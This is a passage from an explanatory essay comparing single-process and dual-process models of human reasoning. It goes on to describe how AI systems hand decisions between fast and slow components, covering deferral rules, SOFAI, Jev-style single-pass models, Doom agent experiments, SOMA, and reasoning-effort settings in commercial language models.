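In this model, raising the boundary doesn't necessarily help people who rely heavily on the stereotype, because the group sizes hardly affect the evidence they accumulate. Simply telling them to think harder may therefore not work. This is still a prediction, since the task called for rapid answers and didn't test what happened when people took longer. Someone who stopped to think might notice the group sizes and give them more weight, which would change the evidence as well as the boundary.

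A race model can also explain why time pressure increases belief bias. Suppose belief adds two points a second to one answer from the start, while logic adds five points a second to the other, starting after the first second. With a boundary of 2 points, belief reaches it after 1 second, and logic would have taken 1.4. With a boundary of 6, logic reaches it after 2.2 seconds, and belief would have taken 3. If time pressure lowers the boundary, it can therefore shift people from logic to belief without any guessing or change of mechanism.

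This answers Evans and Stanovich's point about random errors, but the example assumes that logical evidence arrives late and doesn't explain why. A two-system theorist could say that the slow system produces it. A race model describes how evidence turns into a choice, and that evidence could come from one system or two.

### Six models of the bat and ball

The most direct test so far is *Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, 2025). De Neys is a co-author, so the paper does not come from opponents of two-system models. The researchers used data from two-response experiments, in which people answer each problem twice. Their models keep two totals of evidence, one for the logical answer and one for the tempting error.

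They compared six models, which differ in what may change between the first answer and the final one:

| Models | What may change | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | Both answers come from the same process |
| Second group | Inhibition, or how fast evidence accumulates | Deliberation works differently from intuition |
| Third group | Inhibition, speed or the boundary, depending on confidence in the first answer | Low confidence also triggers the deliberation |

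The default model scored best on average and was the best model for about 70% of individuals. It captured the main patterns in accuracy, response times and confidence, on problems with and without conflict. A model from the third group, in which confidence in the first answer sets the boundary for the second, was better for a minority of them. Purcell and colleagues conclude that the same mechanisms may produce both intuitive and deliberate answers.

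The scoring method, the Bayesian information criterion, affects this result. A model scores better the more likely it makes the data, and worse for every adjustable setting. If a person has contributed 100 observations, one extra setting must make the data more than ten times as likely before it improves the score. The default model can therefore score best even if something did change between the two answers, when the change was too small, or the data too few, to show it. Most people in two-response experiments also give the same answer twice, so there are few corrections for the more complex models to explain. It would help to know whether the minority that the confidence model fitted better were the people who changed their minds.

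Purcell and colleagues had also not finished testing parameter recovery. In this test, researchers simulate data from chosen settings, fit the model to those data, and check whether they get the same settings back. If they don't, a fitted value for inhibition, for example, may mean very little. A good companion test would be to simulate data in which the boundary does change and see how often the default model is still selected.

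*Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, a later preprint on the project, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It again compares six models on two-response versions of the bat-and-ball problem, from a single-process default to models in which confidence regulates the thinking. All six reproduce the core findings, and even the simplest captures many of the patterns. The preprint concludes that two-system theories are underdetermined, meaning that their usual verbal claims are compatible with several mechanisms. This supports the single-process view less strongly than the "best for 70%" result, but it counts just as much against citing the same findings as proof of two systems.

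### The same model with and without deliberation

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested the idea with a different task and kind of model. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, they saw whether four experts expected each stock to do well, and how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 of the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and reflectively and take their time.

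They favour a parallel constraint satisfaction model, which treats a decision as a search for the most coherent interpretation of the evidence. Suppose the four experts have been right 80%, 70%, 65% and 55% of the time. The first recommends stock A, the second and fourth recommend B, and the third recommends both.

1. Each expert and each stock is a node in a network. An expert's node receives input of (v − 0.5)^P, where v is the expert's success rate and P is how sensitive the person is to differences between experts. If P is 2, the inputs are 0.09, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the first expert counts for more than the second and fourth together.
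2. The experts' nodes activate the stocks they recommend and suppress the ones they advise against. The two stocks also suppress each other.
3. The influence runs backwards too. As stock A pulls ahead, the expert who recommended it gains activation and the experts who preferred B lose some.
4. All the nodes update together, over and over, until the network settles.
5. The person picks the more active stock, in this case A. The number of updates predicts how long the decision takes, and the gap between the stocks predicts how confident the person feels.

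Forst and Glöckner compared this model with three step-by-step strategies. A person could follow the best expert who prefers one stock, count recommendations without weighting them (which would favour B here), or add up the weighted recommendations.

The instructions worked. People told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for those told to be intuitive, and chose the stock that probability theory favours 91% of the time instead of 87%. Yet the network model best described most people in both groups, 63% of those told to be intuitive and 54% of those told to deliberate. Weighted adding came second, with 24% and 33%, and the simpler strategies were rare. The difference in these percentages between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

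That difference is in the direction a two-system theory predicts, since people used adding more and the network process less when they deliberated. Forst and Glöckner had planned for a difference of 0.30 on a standard measure of association and found 0.20, so they could easily have missed a modest shift. Two other results favour a single process. The network model's predictions matched people's choices better when they deliberated (95% against 91%), and also matched their decision times and confidence better.

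Much of the evidence for distinguishing the models comes from decision times. People decided faster when the experts mostly agreed, as the network model predicts. Someone who always adds up all the recommendations should take about the same time on every problem, because each contained the same amount of information. But a person who adds in steps might also recheck the sum when the totals are close, and the version of weighted adding in the comparison doesn't account for that.

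The two leading single-process accounts also conflict. If deliberating meant raising a boundary, so that people required more evidence before deciding, people told to deliberate should have felt more confident, but they didn't. Forst and Glöckner add that people tend to re-evaluate the evidence as they decide, which step 3 explains but simple accumulation doesn't.

### Reflective people

Researchers can also use test scores, rather than instructions, to compare more and less deliberate thinkers. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) reanalysed about 61,600 choices between stocks made by 249 people who had also taken a seven-question version of Frederick's test.

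People with higher test scores made more rational choices (a correlation of 0.32), but they didn't take longer (−0.03) or feel more confident (0.03). The network model again fitted people at every level of the test, matching 84% of the choices of those who got nothing right and 91% for those with a perfect score. Low scorers were no more likely to use simpler strategies. Glöckner and Jekel suggest that reflective people use the same process more efficiently and consistently.

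The results count against the idea that reflective people differ only in setting a higher boundary, since that would make them slower and more confident. They don't count against race models in general, because someone who accumulates evidence faster could have a higher boundary and still finish in the same time.

The data don't fully support the paper's title. The study is correlational, and the comparison of processes was exploratory. Test scores were also strongly correlated with intelligence (0.62). When the researchers controlled for intelligence, the link between reflection and rational choice fell by more than half, and the remaining link could have been due to chance. It isn't clear that high scorers deliberated more, because they took no longer over the test questions. The study may have compared more and less able people who were all thinking in much the same way. However, people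 who took longer over the stocks did choose better (0.40), whatever their test score.

### Problems that need steps

All of this evidence comes from tasks where people choose between answers already available. The four experts' opinions are on the screen, and each one immediately supports a stock. A person told to take their time can look again and weigh the opinions more carefully, but has no particular reason to start calculating.

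The participants' own reports suggest that being told to deliberate didn't make them calculate. Forst and Glöckner asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they had used mathematical formulas. The average was 1.9 in the intuitive group and 2.0 in the deliberate group. The deliberate group also didn't describe their thinking as reliably more rule-based or sequential. In an earlier eye-tracking study with a similar task, Horstmann and colleagues found that telling people to deliberate mainly made them double-check. Telling them to *calculate* weighted sums produced a different pattern, with unusually long looks at each piece of information. So people can do something that looks different from intuition on this kind of task, but telling them to take their time doesn't make them do it.

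Forst and Glöckner accept that tasks requiring sequential, effortful work may involve a different kind of process, and they limit their conclusion to this task and this instruction. That limit seems right, but the conclusion still matters because many experiments use similar instructions and treat whatever follows as slow thinking.

These models leave out problems such as long multiplication. A person may have a vague sense that 17 × 24 is around 400, but they have to work in stages to get 408. A race between "408" and "400" can begin only after something has produced "408". The models of the bat-and-ball problem have the same gap, because they include a total for the logical answer from the start. That is reasonable for people who think of "5 cents" quickly, but it doesn't explain how anyone works out the answer for the first time.

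A defender of one process could treat the multiplication as a chain of fast steps, with a small race or a brief settling of the network at each step. The experiments don't rule this out. But the explanation would then depend mostly on the order of the steps and the memory that holds each result while the person works out the next, and these are what Evans and Stanovich mean by slow thinking. Hayes and colleagues propose to treat reasoning in general as weighing several cues, which hardly fits multiplication, though it fits the stocks very well.

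### A rule for going on

De Neys argues that his questions about switching also apply to single-process theories, which must explain why people sometimes stop at their first thought and sometimes put in more effort. In 2021 he had gone further, arguing that experiments could not settle the debate over one process or two and that it mattered little to science. In *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021), Dewey replies that this is true only while the two sides argue about defining properties. Dewey proposes that they argue instead about whether thinking uses two interestingly different types of algorithm. Counting clues and multiplying in stages look like good candidates for two types, but quick and slow choices between stocks don't.

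De Neys is right that a single process doesn't remove the question of how the handoff works, but it does change the question. In a race model, no other system takes over. The person considers one clue after another until one answer reaches the boundary. The handoff becomes a rule for when to keep sampling clues, and "deliberation" means sampling for a long time.

This rule avoids several of the difficulties of two-system models. It depends only on the evidence collected so far, so a person can begin deliberating without already having the deliberate answer. Only the running totals pass from the early part of the process to the later part. The rule also explains why conflict slows people down without a separate conflict detector. With a boundary of 10, a person needs only ten clues if they all agree but up to 19 if they are evenly divided. This simple race therefore always ends by the nineteenth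 clue. A model that tracks only the *difference* between the totals has no such limit, because the difference can stay near zero indefinitely.

Something still has to set the boundary. Instructions, the stakes or past experience could set it before the problem begins, which raises no regress. In the model that fitted a minority of Purcell's participants better, confidence in the first answer sets the boundary for the second. This is close to De Neys's proposal that low confidence leads to more thinking, although the model uses a single mechanism throughout. The network theory is similar. As Forst and Glöckner describe it, the search for coherence always runs, and if coherence stays below a threshold, deliberation begins, to check the information or change how the person represents it. So this "one-process" theory has both a threshold for deliberation and operations that occur only when coherence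 stays below it.

Like De Neys's formula, continued sampling does nothing for a confident mistake, because "10 cents" reaches the boundary before anything can oppose it.

The rule is least convincing when there is nothing to sample. The square root of 19,163 brings no answer to mind, so no evidence accumulates and the total never reaches the boundary. The person has to start a procedure that creates evidence, which means choosing what to do next as well as whether to continue. A single-process theory could include a rule for that choice, but the rule would do the same job as the switch in a two-system model. Researchers could test how much such a rule adds by having people produce a number for problems like 17 × 24 in two-response experiments, and checking whether any model with the same settings at both steps can predict the final answers.

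## AI systems that pass hard decisions from a fast component to a slow one

When engineers build a machine from a cheap model and an expensive one, nobody has to ask whether it has one process or two, but somebody has to write the switch. Machine-learning researchers call it deferral when a cheap model passes a case to a costlier one or to a person. Deferring is worthwhile if:

(slow accuracy − fast accuracy) × stake > cost

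The accuracies are each model's chance of getting this particular case right. The stake is how much better a right answer is than a wrong one, and the cost covers the extra computing and waiting. This is the value of computation again, in the case where the only extra thinking available is running the slow model.

Suppose a company sorts customers' messages, each correctly sorted message saves it $2, and running the slow model costs 10 cents.

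| Message | Fast model | Slow model | Expected gain | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 95% | 97% | $0.04 | No |
| Complaint about two things at once | 60% | 85% | $0.50 | Yes |
| Garbled, with half the text missing | 30% | 32% | $0.04 | No |
| Legal threat that looks routine | 90% | 99% | $0.18 | Yes |

The fast model is least likely to be right about the garbled message, but the slow model can't read the missing text either, so deferring it would waste money. Low confidence alone is therefore not a reason to defer. A switch that deferred every message below 80% confidence would misroute both the garbled message and the legal threat.

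The hard part is estimating the slow model's accuracy without running it.

### SOFAI

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, makes this estimate from past experience. Its design is close to the default-interventionist model. A fast solver always answers first, and a slow solver runs only when a separate metacognitive module calls it. In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested it on finding routes across a grid. The program loses 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken rule, such as entering a forbidden cell, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. It starts without information about where the goal is or what the rules are.

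For each move, SOFAI works like this:

1. The fast solver proposes a move, usually the one with the best past results, and gives its confidence.
2. The module sets its trust in the fast solver to that confidence or to the share of the solver's past moves that broke no rule, whichever is lower.
3. If trust is above a level called risk aversion, and the route is going about as well as usual, the module accepts the move.
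4. Otherwise, it divides the slow solver's expected running time by the time left. If the result is more than 1, there isn't enough time, so it accepts the move.
5. If there is time, it calls the slow solver when the expected improvement in reward is at least as large as this cost.

The module also occasionally chooses a solver at random, to keep learning about both. Between routes, it replays some earlier ones using only the slow solver. If the replays turn out better than the originals, the module becomes more likely to call the slow solver.

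Step 5 is the deferral rule with rewards in place of accuracies. The module can decide whether to call the slow solver without knowing its answer, so the rule isn't circular. But the rule compares an expected improvement in points with the fraction of the remaining time the slow solver would use, which can't exceed 1. Unless the program rescales the points, almost any expected improvement justifies calling the slow solver.

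The slow solver is also an odd example of slow thinking. It has two estimates of each move's quality, one that includes the penalties and one that ignores them. It switches attention between them at random and adds up preferences until one move reaches a threshold. This is a form of evidence accumulation, which could describe fast thinking just as well. The estimates come from Q-learning, a standard kind of model-free learning.

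The researchers ran 500 routes on each of 10 grids. These are the averages when the fast solver made 25% of its moves at random, the setting that worked best:

| | Time | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI did better than the slow solver in less than a third of the time. With a fast solver that made no random moves, SOFAI still earned a better reward (−156) but needed 16.3 moves, because the fast solver tended to get stuck in loops. With a completely random fast solver, SOFAI mostly used the slow solver and performed about as well as that solver alone.

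Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut the average number of broken rules from 1.8 to 0.9. The main results match those at the higher setting. Trust can't be above 1, so when risk aversion is 1, step 3 never accepts a move and the fast solver's confidence makes no difference. The main results therefore support comparing expected rewards, but they don't show that confidence is a good trigger for the slow solver.

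In another set of runs, SOFAI scored lower than the slow solver alone (−196 versus −158), but again took about a third of the time. These runs varied how far a route could fall behind before failing step 3. This affected the results, so risk aversion must have been below 1. Whether SOFAI outscores its slow solver or is only a faster substitute seems to depend on the settings.

### A quick check before a careful one

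Deciding whether to defer also takes time. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of SOFAI that plans sequences of actions and splits this decision into two stages. Its fast solver reuses the plan from the most similar past problem or gets one from a language model trained on plans. Its slow solver is a conventional planning program.

The quick check multiplies the fast solver's confidence by its record, which is the average share of goals its past plans achieved. The module accepts the plan if the result is at least 0.6 and the plan achieves at least half the goals. With a confidence of 0.8 and a record of 0.7, the result is 0.56, so the module moves on to the careful check.

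That check estimates how difficult the problem is and how long the slow solver will need. If the slow solver needs 15 of the remaining 60 seconds, the module multiplies that fraction, 0.25, by 0.4, which reflects its risk aversion, and subtracts the result from 1, giving the slow solver a score of 0.90. If the fast plan achieves 80% of the goals and the fast solver has a record of 0.7, the plan scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the module calls the slow solver. If the plan achieved every goal and the fast solver had a record of 0.95, the plan would score 0.95 and the module would keep it.

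The designers stopped the regress by letting easy cases skip the careful check and by not adding a third stage to decide between the first two. The formula treats any plan the slow solver finishes as completely correct, which is reasonable for a planning program that guarantees its solutions but not for a language model.

The planning program alone solved 586 of 700 block-stacking problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The best combination solved 671, but took an average of 18 seconds instead of 12. On 240 harder problems, about which characters know how a coin has landed, the number solved rose from 149 to 222 and the average time fell from 43 to 14 seconds. But a plan counted as a solution even if it achieved only about half the goals. A version that reused past plans at random solved 181 of the harder problems, so some of the improvement came from accepting partial plans.

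### Models that answer in a single pass

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it calls the first "System One model". A program sends Jev a description of a situation and some questions, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. *TypedBench* (2026) lists three kinds of question: choosing among up to 255 options, giving a score on a scale with 2 to 10 levels, and answering yes or no. Jev answers them all in a single pass through its network, whereas a language model needs a new pass for every word or part of a word.

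In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a customer complains that payouts keep failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the message belonged with the billing team and 0.89 that it needed a reply that day. Jev took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast language model.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), says that Jev is about a hundred times faster and more efficient than existing language models on suitable tasks. In the Jevals example it was only three times faster. Jev is cheap to use. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports sending it 346,009 requests for less than $10. Almeida also says that Jev can't hallucinate, which is true in the sense that it can't invent an answer that isn't on the list, but it can still pick the wrong one.

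Many developers have since released similar models, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a community index of more than 170. These models are natural candidates for the fast half of a two-part system. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists "confidence-gated routing", in which a program uses the model's confidence to decide where a case goes next.

Jev needs help with some tasks. Deußer and colleagues found that it chose the best action in 90% of blackjack decisions but completed only 35% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based test that requires a series of actions.

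### Calibration and discrimination

TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* explains that the goal is for answers given an 80% probability to be right about 80% of the time. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can produce probabilities without being calibrated, and that developers have to test calibration on the data they will use. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, these models often overstate the probability of their top answer, and their calibration changes with the wording of the question.

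A useful switch from the fast component to the slow one needs discrimination as well as calibration. Its confidence scores should tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

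Suppose three fast models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A slow model would get 80% right, whichever questions it received.

| Fast model | Confidence | AUROC | Right after deferring the 50 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every question | 0.50 | 70 |
| B | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0.81 | 85 |
| C | Same answers as B, half the confidence | 0.81 | 85 |

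Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which cases to defer. Model C is badly calibrated but works as well as Model B, because when a system defers a fixed share of cases, only the order of their confidence scores matters. Calibration matters more when the stakes vary from case to case, because the deferral rule then needs accurate probabilities.

### Fast and slow models in Doom

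In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested several of the new models on Doom, a shooting game in which the player fights through a maze of rooms to an exit. Every half-second, a fast model reads a description of the situation and picks a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or exploring.

Bailo first tested the models outside live play, on 900 questions from 42 games, 600 about commands and 300 about weapons. An answer counted as right if it matched a simple set of rules for playing the game. On the command questions, five fast models with no training on the game had similar accuracy, from 54% to 60%, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The slow model, Qwen3.6 with reasoning on, got 69% right. The table shows the results when four of the fast models deferred the 30% of answers they were least confident about.

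| Fast model | Right alone | AUROC | Right with deferral | Gain over deferring at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The most accurate model, Kev 9B, was one of the worst choices for the fast component. Clef-Flash was the best calibrated of the five models, but its AUROC was only 0.68. Across nine untrained models, each tested with the options in two orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87.

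Picking the best model after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. Bailo therefore repeatedly split the games in half, chose the model and the share to defer using one half, and measured the gain on the other. The gain was 13 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18, and fell to 8 points when the options appeared in random order. The combination did not reliably beat the slow model alone in either case, so the main benefit was roughly matching the slow model's accuracy while running it much less often.

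The base version of Laya was right in 98% of fights and at none of the exits, and it was more confident in fights. Within a single kind of situation, though, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.52). Confidence that only distinguished between kinds of situation was good enough for Doom, but it might be useless for a task in which every question is of the same kind.

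The gain from deferring also depends on the slow model's accuracy. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.6 tended, like the fast models, to collect items when it should have done something else, and the gain for the base version of Laya fell from 15 points to 7. Another fast model, which Bailo had trained on the game, got 86% right and had an AUROC of 0.86. Deferring 30% of its answers lowered its accuracy to 84% because the slow model was worse at the task.

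### Why the gains disappeared in live play

Bailo then ran 33 live three-minute games, all on one map, and no version reached the exit. The game kept going while the slow model ran. The table gives averages over three games for the main versions, all using the typed-decisions version of Laya. In the last four versions, the agent followed a plan until it succeeded, failed, took heavy damage or ran out of time.

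| Version | Areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Slow model called when confidence is low | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Slow model called when progress stalls | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Slow model called in either case | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed command to explore, in either case | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The agent covered as much ground with the fixed command as with the slow model's plans, so most of the improvement came from sticking with exploration. The slow model may have kept the agent alive longer, but three games are too few to be sure.

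One reason the earlier gains didn't carry over is that exploring was never the correct answer under the question set's rules, although the agent usually needed to explore.

The slow model also had unlimited time on the questions. In a live game, the fast model makes about 350 decisions, so deferring 30% of them would mean 105 calls to the slow model. At nine seconds each, those calls would take nearly 16 minutes, but the game lasts only three. A single plan therefore had to replace many decisions, and by the time it took effect, it was typically based on a view of the game 9 to 29 seconds old.

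As with the garbled message, the slow model had little advantage at closed doors, where thinking couldn't make up for missing information. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, but the game description didn't show which doors were locked. In the table's three versions that called the slow model, all 25 failed plans ended at a closed door. The slow model concluded 17 times that it needed a key and chose only once to open the door. Without the hint about keys, it went back to collecting items.

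Most of the live games didn't use the best fast model. Bailo had chosen the typed-decisions version of Laya after a small pilot, but its gain on the larger set of questions was only 5 points. The base version did badly because it stood still for the whole game when left alone, which a test of separate questions couldn't reveal. It visited 66 areas with the slow model's help and 81 with the fixed command.

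### What should call the slow component?

A confidence trigger can prevent a mistake, but it misses mistakes the fast component makes confidently. A progress trigger can catch those if they have visible results. In Bailo's system, the progress trigger called the slow model if the agent barely moved, repeated a command too often, couldn't carry out its commands or reached nowhere new. This kind of trigger works only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when an agent walks into a wall but not when it deletes a file.

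Other systems use only one trigger, either uncertainty or a problem during the task. Bailo describes an agent called ReDAct, in which a small language model defers to a large one when its uncertainty passes a threshold. By deferring about 15% of its decisions, the agent matched the large model's performance on two sets of tasks. SwiftSage switches to its slow planner after problems such as a lack of reward or an invalid action. In DoReMi, a robot system, a model that can interpret images monitors the robot and triggers replanning when something violates the current plan's conditions.

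In the Doom games, the system visited more areas when stalled progress triggered the slow model than when low confidence did. Bailo doesn't treat this as a real difference because each trigger was tested in only three games.

Some systems avoid the choice by keeping the slow component running. AgileThinker runs a fast and a slow process side by side, and the fast one can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. GR00T N1, a model for controlling robots, runs its slow component at a fixed rate. These designs resemble the parallel-competitive model, and De Neys's objection about waste applies to them too. But if computing power is plentiful and delay is harmful, as it can be for a moving robot, wasting some computation may be better than waiting for a slow component to start.

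A slow component can also hand work to a fast one. *Bongard* (2026) mentions a system for controlling a phone in which a slow model makes the plan and Jev carries out the individual actions. This saves time and money but makes the system slightly less successful.

### A fast model that watches a slow one

A fast model can also help decide when slow thinking should end. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already confirmed, or notice that a question lacks necessary information and answer it anyway. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, used Jev to watch for these two problems while a reasoning model worked:

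1. The reasoning model pauses about every 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Jev reads the question and the recent reasoning, and gives the probability, p, that a description of the problem fits, such as "has an answer but keeps rechecking it for no stated reason".
2. SOMA adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to a running score, which can't fall below 0. The score rises when p is above 0.5 and falls when it is below.
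3. The first time the score rises above 0, SOMA inserts a reminder to consider whether the checking is useful, and resets the score.
4. If the score then reaches a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and makes the model either answer or say that the question has no answer. If the score falls back to 0, the model carries on.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5, and after the reminder Jev gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The score rises to 0.85, falls to 0.44 and then rises to 1.83, so SOMA steps in at the third pause. This is evidence accumulation again, used here to decide when to stop. Qian and colleagues chose each threshold on practice questions, to limit how many right answers SOMA would spoil. In one case the threshold was only 0.25, so a single probability above 0.56 after the reminder was enough to end the reasoning.

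They tested SOMA with two small reasoning models:

| | Qwen3-8B alone | With SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | With SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary problems | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Change in tokens on those problems | | −36% | | −16% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

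Most of the effect came from ending the reasoning. In a smaller test, reminders alone saved 16% and 3% of the tokens and hardly changed how often the models declined unanswerable questions. The savings don't account for the calls to Jev at every pause, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure whether the whole system was faster.

Jev only has to detect signs of trouble in the text, so it doesn't need the right answer. SOMA doesn't catch a wrong answer if the reasoning model stops as soon as it reaches it, because the text then shows no such signs.

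Whether SOMA is worth using for unanswerable questions depends on how common they are. With SOMA, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 16.7 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3.8 points, to 84.9%. If both kinds of error matter equally, SOMA helps at these settings only when more than about 19% of questions are unanswerable. Half the questions in the test sets were unanswerable, which is probably a far larger share than most users would ask.

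## Language models that decide for themselves how long to think

A single language model can be both fast and slow. It produces text one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. Every pass uses the same layers and the same weights (the numbers the network learned in training), so the amount of computation per token is roughly fixed. The main way for the model to do more computation on a question is to write more tokens before the answer.

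A model asked for 17 × 24 can answer 408 immediately, but then it has to do the whole multiplication in the one or two passes that produce the answer. It can also write out the smaller products first, as a person would, and then add them up. Each pass takes the earlier output as input, so the text works as a memory. Sotala thinks people's slow thinking is also a chain of fast steps, but in a language model we can see the steps written out. If the working takes 40 tokens and the answer takes one, the slow way needs about 40 times as many passes.

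If the model writes "10 cents" before its reasons, the reasons can't change the answer it has already written.

A prompt can ask a model to answer immediately or to work through the steps. A model trained to reason can also choose for itself, by starting its reply with either a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning or the first word of the answer. The network gives every possible next token a probability and the software picks one, so the decision to think can come from a single fast pass, just as any other token does.

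### Who makes the choice

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a separate router to choose between a fast model for most questions and a deeper reasoning model for harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were measurably correct.

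Someone who believes a fast wrong answer won't switch models or complain, so the first two of those signals can't show the router that it should have called the slow model.

Automatic routing soon became less common. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and Go subscribers that December. The system card had also announced a plan to merge the two models into one, and ChatGPT now comes close to that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users set the amount of thinking with a slider. GPT-6 Sol runs at every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses a different model. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna whether or not they press the Think button.

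According to an earlier version of the same OpenAI page, Instant doesn't move up to a higher level for complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans, even if the user types "think harder". Business customers can still turn on automatic extra thinking. Most other people now have to make the handoff themselves before they see an answer, and someone who thinks the bat-and-ball problem is easy has no reason to touch the slider.

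Developers can leave more of this decision to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides on each request how much to think, so it may not reason at all about a simple factual question but reason at length about a difficult bug. Developers can set one of five effort levels, from low to max. At higher levels Claude thinks more often and more deeply, but no level guarantees that it will think. Anthropic's software writes the level into the prompt, so the network receives the setting as text. A sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" works in much the same way, although asking Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably make it think less. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer, which could be a problem if the hard question comes at the end.

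Google and OpenAI also combine a developer setting with the model's own judgement. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes models that by default adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request, within a level the developer can change. OpenAI offers developers up to seven settings, from none to max, and its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any setting.

Developers can no longer switch off reasoning in the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the reasoning setting "none", and Anthropic's *Effort* says that Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to disable thinking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists several models that do accept "none", including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, so developers can run the same weights with or without reasoning.

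An effort level is different from a hard limit on tokens, which, as Google explains, cuts the model off without changing how much reasoning it attempts. The developer may then pay for the reasoning and get no answer, whereas a person who runs out of time on a word puzzle can at least guess.

More effort also isn't always worthwhile. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gets most of the improvement by the "high" effort level. Gains above that are uneven, and the step from the second-highest level to the highest often adds very little. Anthropic advises developers to compare the levels on their own tasks, which is sensible but also admits that nobody can set the right level in advance.

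### A price on every token

Training can teach a model when reasoning is worthwhile. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this by turning the value of computation into a reward. Their models are small and old by now, but the formula is simple enough to show what this kind of training encourages:

reward = ln P(right answer | question, reasoning) − ln P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

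P is the probability that the network gives to the right answer, with or without the reasoning as input. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is the benefit of the reasoning, and γ is the penalty for each token, which the researchers set at 0.1. The network being trained supplies both probabilities, so the researchers didn't need another model to grade the reasoning.

Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90% has a benefit of ln 90, or 4.5, which is enough to justify 45 tokens. Raising it from 90% to 99% has a benefit of about 0.1, which is enough to justify one token.

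This reward handles confident mistakes better than the rules for people do. Suppose a network gives "10 cents" a probability of 95% and "5 cents" 1%. De Neys's formula and Keramati's rule both depend on the thinker's own confidence, so neither would trigger reasoning here. The reward depends on the right answer, which the researchers know during training, so reasoning that arrives at 5 cents is rewarded heavily. After training, the model no longer has the right answer to guide it and has to recognise the kind of question on which reasoning used to be rewarded.

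The training goes like this:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question.
2. The researchers score each chain with the formula and subtract the average score for that question.
3. They keep the chains that score above average, and can also throw out any that lead to a wrong answer.
4. They train the original model on the chains they kept. The improved model then writes new chains, for five rounds in all.

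Step 2 partly undoes the formula. The probability of the right answer without reasoning is the same for all four chains, so subtracting the average cancels it. The procedure compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, and compares reasoning with an immediate answer only if one of the four chains is empty.

The penalty per token is also very high. The larger of the two trained models still wrote 146 tokens on average, for a total penalty of 14.6. To offset that, the reasoning would have to make the right answer about two million times more probable. Much of the remaining reasoning probably didn't offset its penalty under the formula, and it survived because the alternatives for the same question were worse.

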